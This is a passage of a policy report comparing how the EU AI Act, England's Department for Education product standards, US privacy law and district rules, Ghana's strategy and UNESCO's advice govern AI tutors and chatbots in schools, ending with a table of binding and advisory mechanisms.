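A high-risk system already on the market before December 2027 comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If a state school counts as a public authority, it could keep using an existing grading tool for more than two and a half years after December 2027. A private school might never have to comply for an old tool. It may be hard to tell whether replacing the language model inside a tool is a significant change.

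Other parts of the Act already apply, including to chatbots outside the high-risk list. Since February 2025, the Act has banned suppliers and schools from using AI to infer pupils' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban could cover features that score pupils' engagement from their faces.

Since August 2026, suppliers have had to make sure people know they are talking to an AI unless it is obvious. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* lists an exception for tools that only help a person who delivers the final response. The exception would probably cover an AI whose drafts a tutor approves and sends, as in the Eedi trial, but not the same AI replying to pupils on its own.

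### England's standards for AI products

The EU's AI Act does not cover an English school that uses AI only within the UK. English schools have the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), a set of product safety standards first published in January 2025 and expanded a year later. These standards are much closer to classroom practice than the AI Act, but they are written as expectations, mainly for companies that sell to schools.

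To keep pupils thinking, the department expects a product not to give full answers by default. The chatbot should start with hints, ask the pupil for a first step or an explanation, and show a full solution only after a "genuine learner attempt". The product should also make it harder for pupils to switch from a tutoring mode to one that gives full solutions more readily, or require a teacher's approval for the switch.

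This is close to GPT Tutor in the Turkish trial, which avoided most of the harm caused by an ordinary chatbot but did not raise exam scores. The department does not define a genuine attempt, so a supplier could argue that any typed guess qualifies. A stricter test would compare the attempt with the problem, but it would need a second model, which would sometimes reject an honest attempt.

Products should also report to teachers how often pupils offload their thinking. Signs of this include clicking to reveal a solution and pasting text into an answer box. A pupil who copies an answer from her phone by hand would show neither sign.

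On safety, the expectations are as follows:

- **Filtering:** It should work throughout a conversation, on any device where the pupil uses a school account, and should catch misspellings and other languages.
- **Logging:** The product should record prompts and responses.
- **Alerts:** The product should alert the school to harmful content and to disclosures that suggest a child is at risk. The school has to enter the contact details of its safeguarding lead, and the supplier has to confirm them, before the product goes live.
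- **Time limits:** The product should enforce limits on use that pupils can't get round. A teacher can override them but has to record a reason.

A supplier could meet the logging standard as written by storing only a chat log, which is not enough to trace the cause of a mistake. The department also expects suppliers to test a new model before release, but it does not clearly say that they should tell schools when the model changes.

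The standards would rule out a product like Jordan, the chatbot that got pupils in Dayton, Ohio, to talk about their feelings. Products should not prompt pupils to discuss personal matters, or have names or characters that suggest a person, except in short role-play tasks such as language practice. They should still detect when a pupil raises something worrying unprompted, and direct the pupil to a person who can help.

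Some related duties do bind English schools. According to *Appropriate Filtering for Education settings* (2026), the statutory guidance on keeping children safe obliges schools to have suitable filters and monitoring and to review them regularly, without blocking so much that they unreasonably restrict teaching. A school can't meet that duty by assuming the AI supplier has dealt with it. Data protection law applies too, and under the regulator's code for children's services, children should know when someone is monitoring them. A school could make the rest of the product standards enforceable by writing them into its contract.

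### American law on pupils' data

US federal law protects pupils' data but does not require AI answers to be correct. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) applies to schools that receive federal education money. It lets parents see their child's education records and limits whom the school can share them with. A chat log that a supplier keeps on the school's behalf probably counts as such a record, so a parent could ask to read it. But FERPA doesn't require the school to have kept it.

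The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data online from children under 13, and bars them from keeping the data indefinitely. Schools often give this consent on parents' behalf when the purpose is educational. The Children's Internet Protection Act requires schools that accept federal discounts on internet access to filter and monitor what pupils do online.

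Some states also require school districts to have an AI policy. Tennessee passed such a law in 2024, and Ohio gave its districts until July 2026 to comply. Many teachers still work without a policy or don't know their school has one. *Schools Should Judge AI by What Students Can Explain Without It*, an opinion piece by Menard in Newsweek, cites a June 2026 NPR/Ipsos poll of 545 teachers in which only a third reported that their school had a formal policy on pupils' use of AI. Menard wants school boards to run a pilot before they approve wider use, and to ask pupils to point out where the tool did too much.

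### Chicago's instruction to check everything

Chicago Public Schools has one of the clearest rules on teachers' checking of AI output. Its *Instructional Practice with AI* page says staff "must always double-check and verify every AI-generated output" and should never copy text straight from a chatbot into material for teachers or pupils. The district also wants staff to compare outside worksheets and lesson plans with its own curriculum standards. It calls these guidelines, so it is unclear what would happen to a teacher who skipped a check.

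The instruction works for a worksheet that a teacher can read in five minutes, but a teacher could not follow it for a chatbot that answers a whole class at once. A school that took it literally could not let pupils use such a chatbot.

Chicago enforces its choice of tools more firmly by blocking unapproved AI products on its network. Suppliers of approved products have agreed not to store data from staff and pupils' interactions or train models on it. This is good for privacy but makes an audit log difficult, because the district has to keep its own record of prompts, sources and replies to have anything to check when a parent complains. Districts could keep the log on their own systems for a fixed period and forbid the supplier to use it for anything else.

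### Moratoriums and company pledges

In September 2026, New York City announced a one-year moratorium on AI tools that pupils use in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles soon announced broad restrictions for pupils of all ages. *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* (Keierleber, 2026) describes the campaign behind these measures, in which New York parents demanded a halt because they saw AI spreading through classrooms without clear benefits or adequate safeguards.

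The case for a moratorium is reasonable, given how few good trials have found lasting gains in learning. A moratorium also gives a school time to write rules before thousands of pupils depend on a product. But it covers only the school's own tools, and pupils who switch to personal devices would be left with chatbots that give them answers instead of tutors that withhold them. New York could learn a lot by comparing pupils' unaided test results before and after the moratorium with those in similar districts.

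About a week after New York's announcement, Microsoft agreed to ten privacy and safety principles drawn up by the American Federation of Teachers, the country's second-largest teachers' union. Districts can add them to their contracts with the company. They include:

- no use of pupils' or teachers' data to train AI models
- no companion chatbots designed to create emotional attachment
- notice of a data breach within 72 hours
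- a right for the district to end the contract and seek damages if Microsoft breaks the terms

Anthropic has since adopted the same standards. On 2 December, Microsoft also published a guide for parents on how its AI tools work in schools and what controls teachers have.

Kelly Clancy, a Brooklyn mother who campaigned for the moratorium, called the standards "a giant nothingburger" because they do not deal adequately with AI's effects on learning and well-being. She has a point about learning, since none of the terms Keierleber reports would stop a chatbot from doing a pupil's homework. But the data terms are more useful than she suggests, because a district that adopts them can take Microsoft to court. An English school can sue over the product standards only if it has put them in a contract.

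Few districts have done so yet, and about two dozen of the country's roughly 13,000 have expressed interest. The pledge also does not bind Google, the largest supplier of educational technology to US schools. Google told districts that they would lose access to its search engine if they opted out of its AI features, and 39 Democrats in Congress have asked federal regulators to investigate. If a district can't switch off the AI without losing search, it has little control over whether pupils see AI answers.

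### Ghana's strategy and UNESCO's advice

Ghana's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* for 2025 to 2035 treats education as a main pillar of the country's plans. Nyaaba, Bugri and colleagues (2026), in *Education-Centered Critical Policy Analysis of AI*, praise its attention to AI literacy, rural areas, local-language data and responsible governance. They find it much weaker on what happens in schools. It leaves these matters underdeveloped:

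- teachers' power to make decisions about AI, and the training of new teachers
- guidance on assessment, and on when people should disclose that they used AI
- safeguards designed for children
- a say for teachers, parents and pupils in how schools use AI

The strategy document also seems to contain AI-generated images without saying so, which sets an awkward example for schools. Nyaaba has an interest in the conclusion because he led the work on GenAITEd Ghana, which offers some of what he finds missing. However, other readers can easily check whether the strategy lacks these rules.

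Ghana's more practical rules come from its Ministry of Education, which required the national apps to pass accuracy tests. The ministry's handbook advises teachers to check the apps' output against the official Teacher Manual, but this is not binding, and a national strategy does not create duties that a parent could enforce. Ghana's Data Protection Act of 2012 is binding, but it covers personal data, not the quality of an AI's answers.

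UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, advises all its member states, including Ghana, on AI. Its 2021 *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* calls for AI systems that people can audit and trace, and for a person or organisation to remain responsible for what those systems do. Its 2023 guidance on generative AI recommends a minimum age of 13 for using these tools in class. A government that followed it would not let nine-year-olds talk to the puddle chatbot on their own, however well the teacher had set it up.

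### Which mechanisms are duties

In this table, "absent" means that none of the laws or standards described above contains a rule on the mechanism.

| Mechanism | EU | England | US | Ghana and UNESCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking AI material against the curriculum | Absent | Absent | Advisory (Chicago) | Advisory (Ghana's handbook) |
| Limits that the teacher controls | Absent | Advisory | Absent | Absent |
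| Confirming a request before the AI answers it | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| An attempt or hints before a full answer | Absent | Advisory | Absent | Absent |
| A person checking or overseeing AI output | Binding from December 2027, high-risk systems only | Absent | Advisory (Chicago) | Advisory |
| Keeping logs | Binding from December 2027, high-risk systems only | Advisory | Absent | Advisory (UNESCO) |
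| Monitoring pupils' use for safety | Absent | Binding on schools in general, advisory for AI alerts | Binding on schools that take federal internet discounts | Absent |
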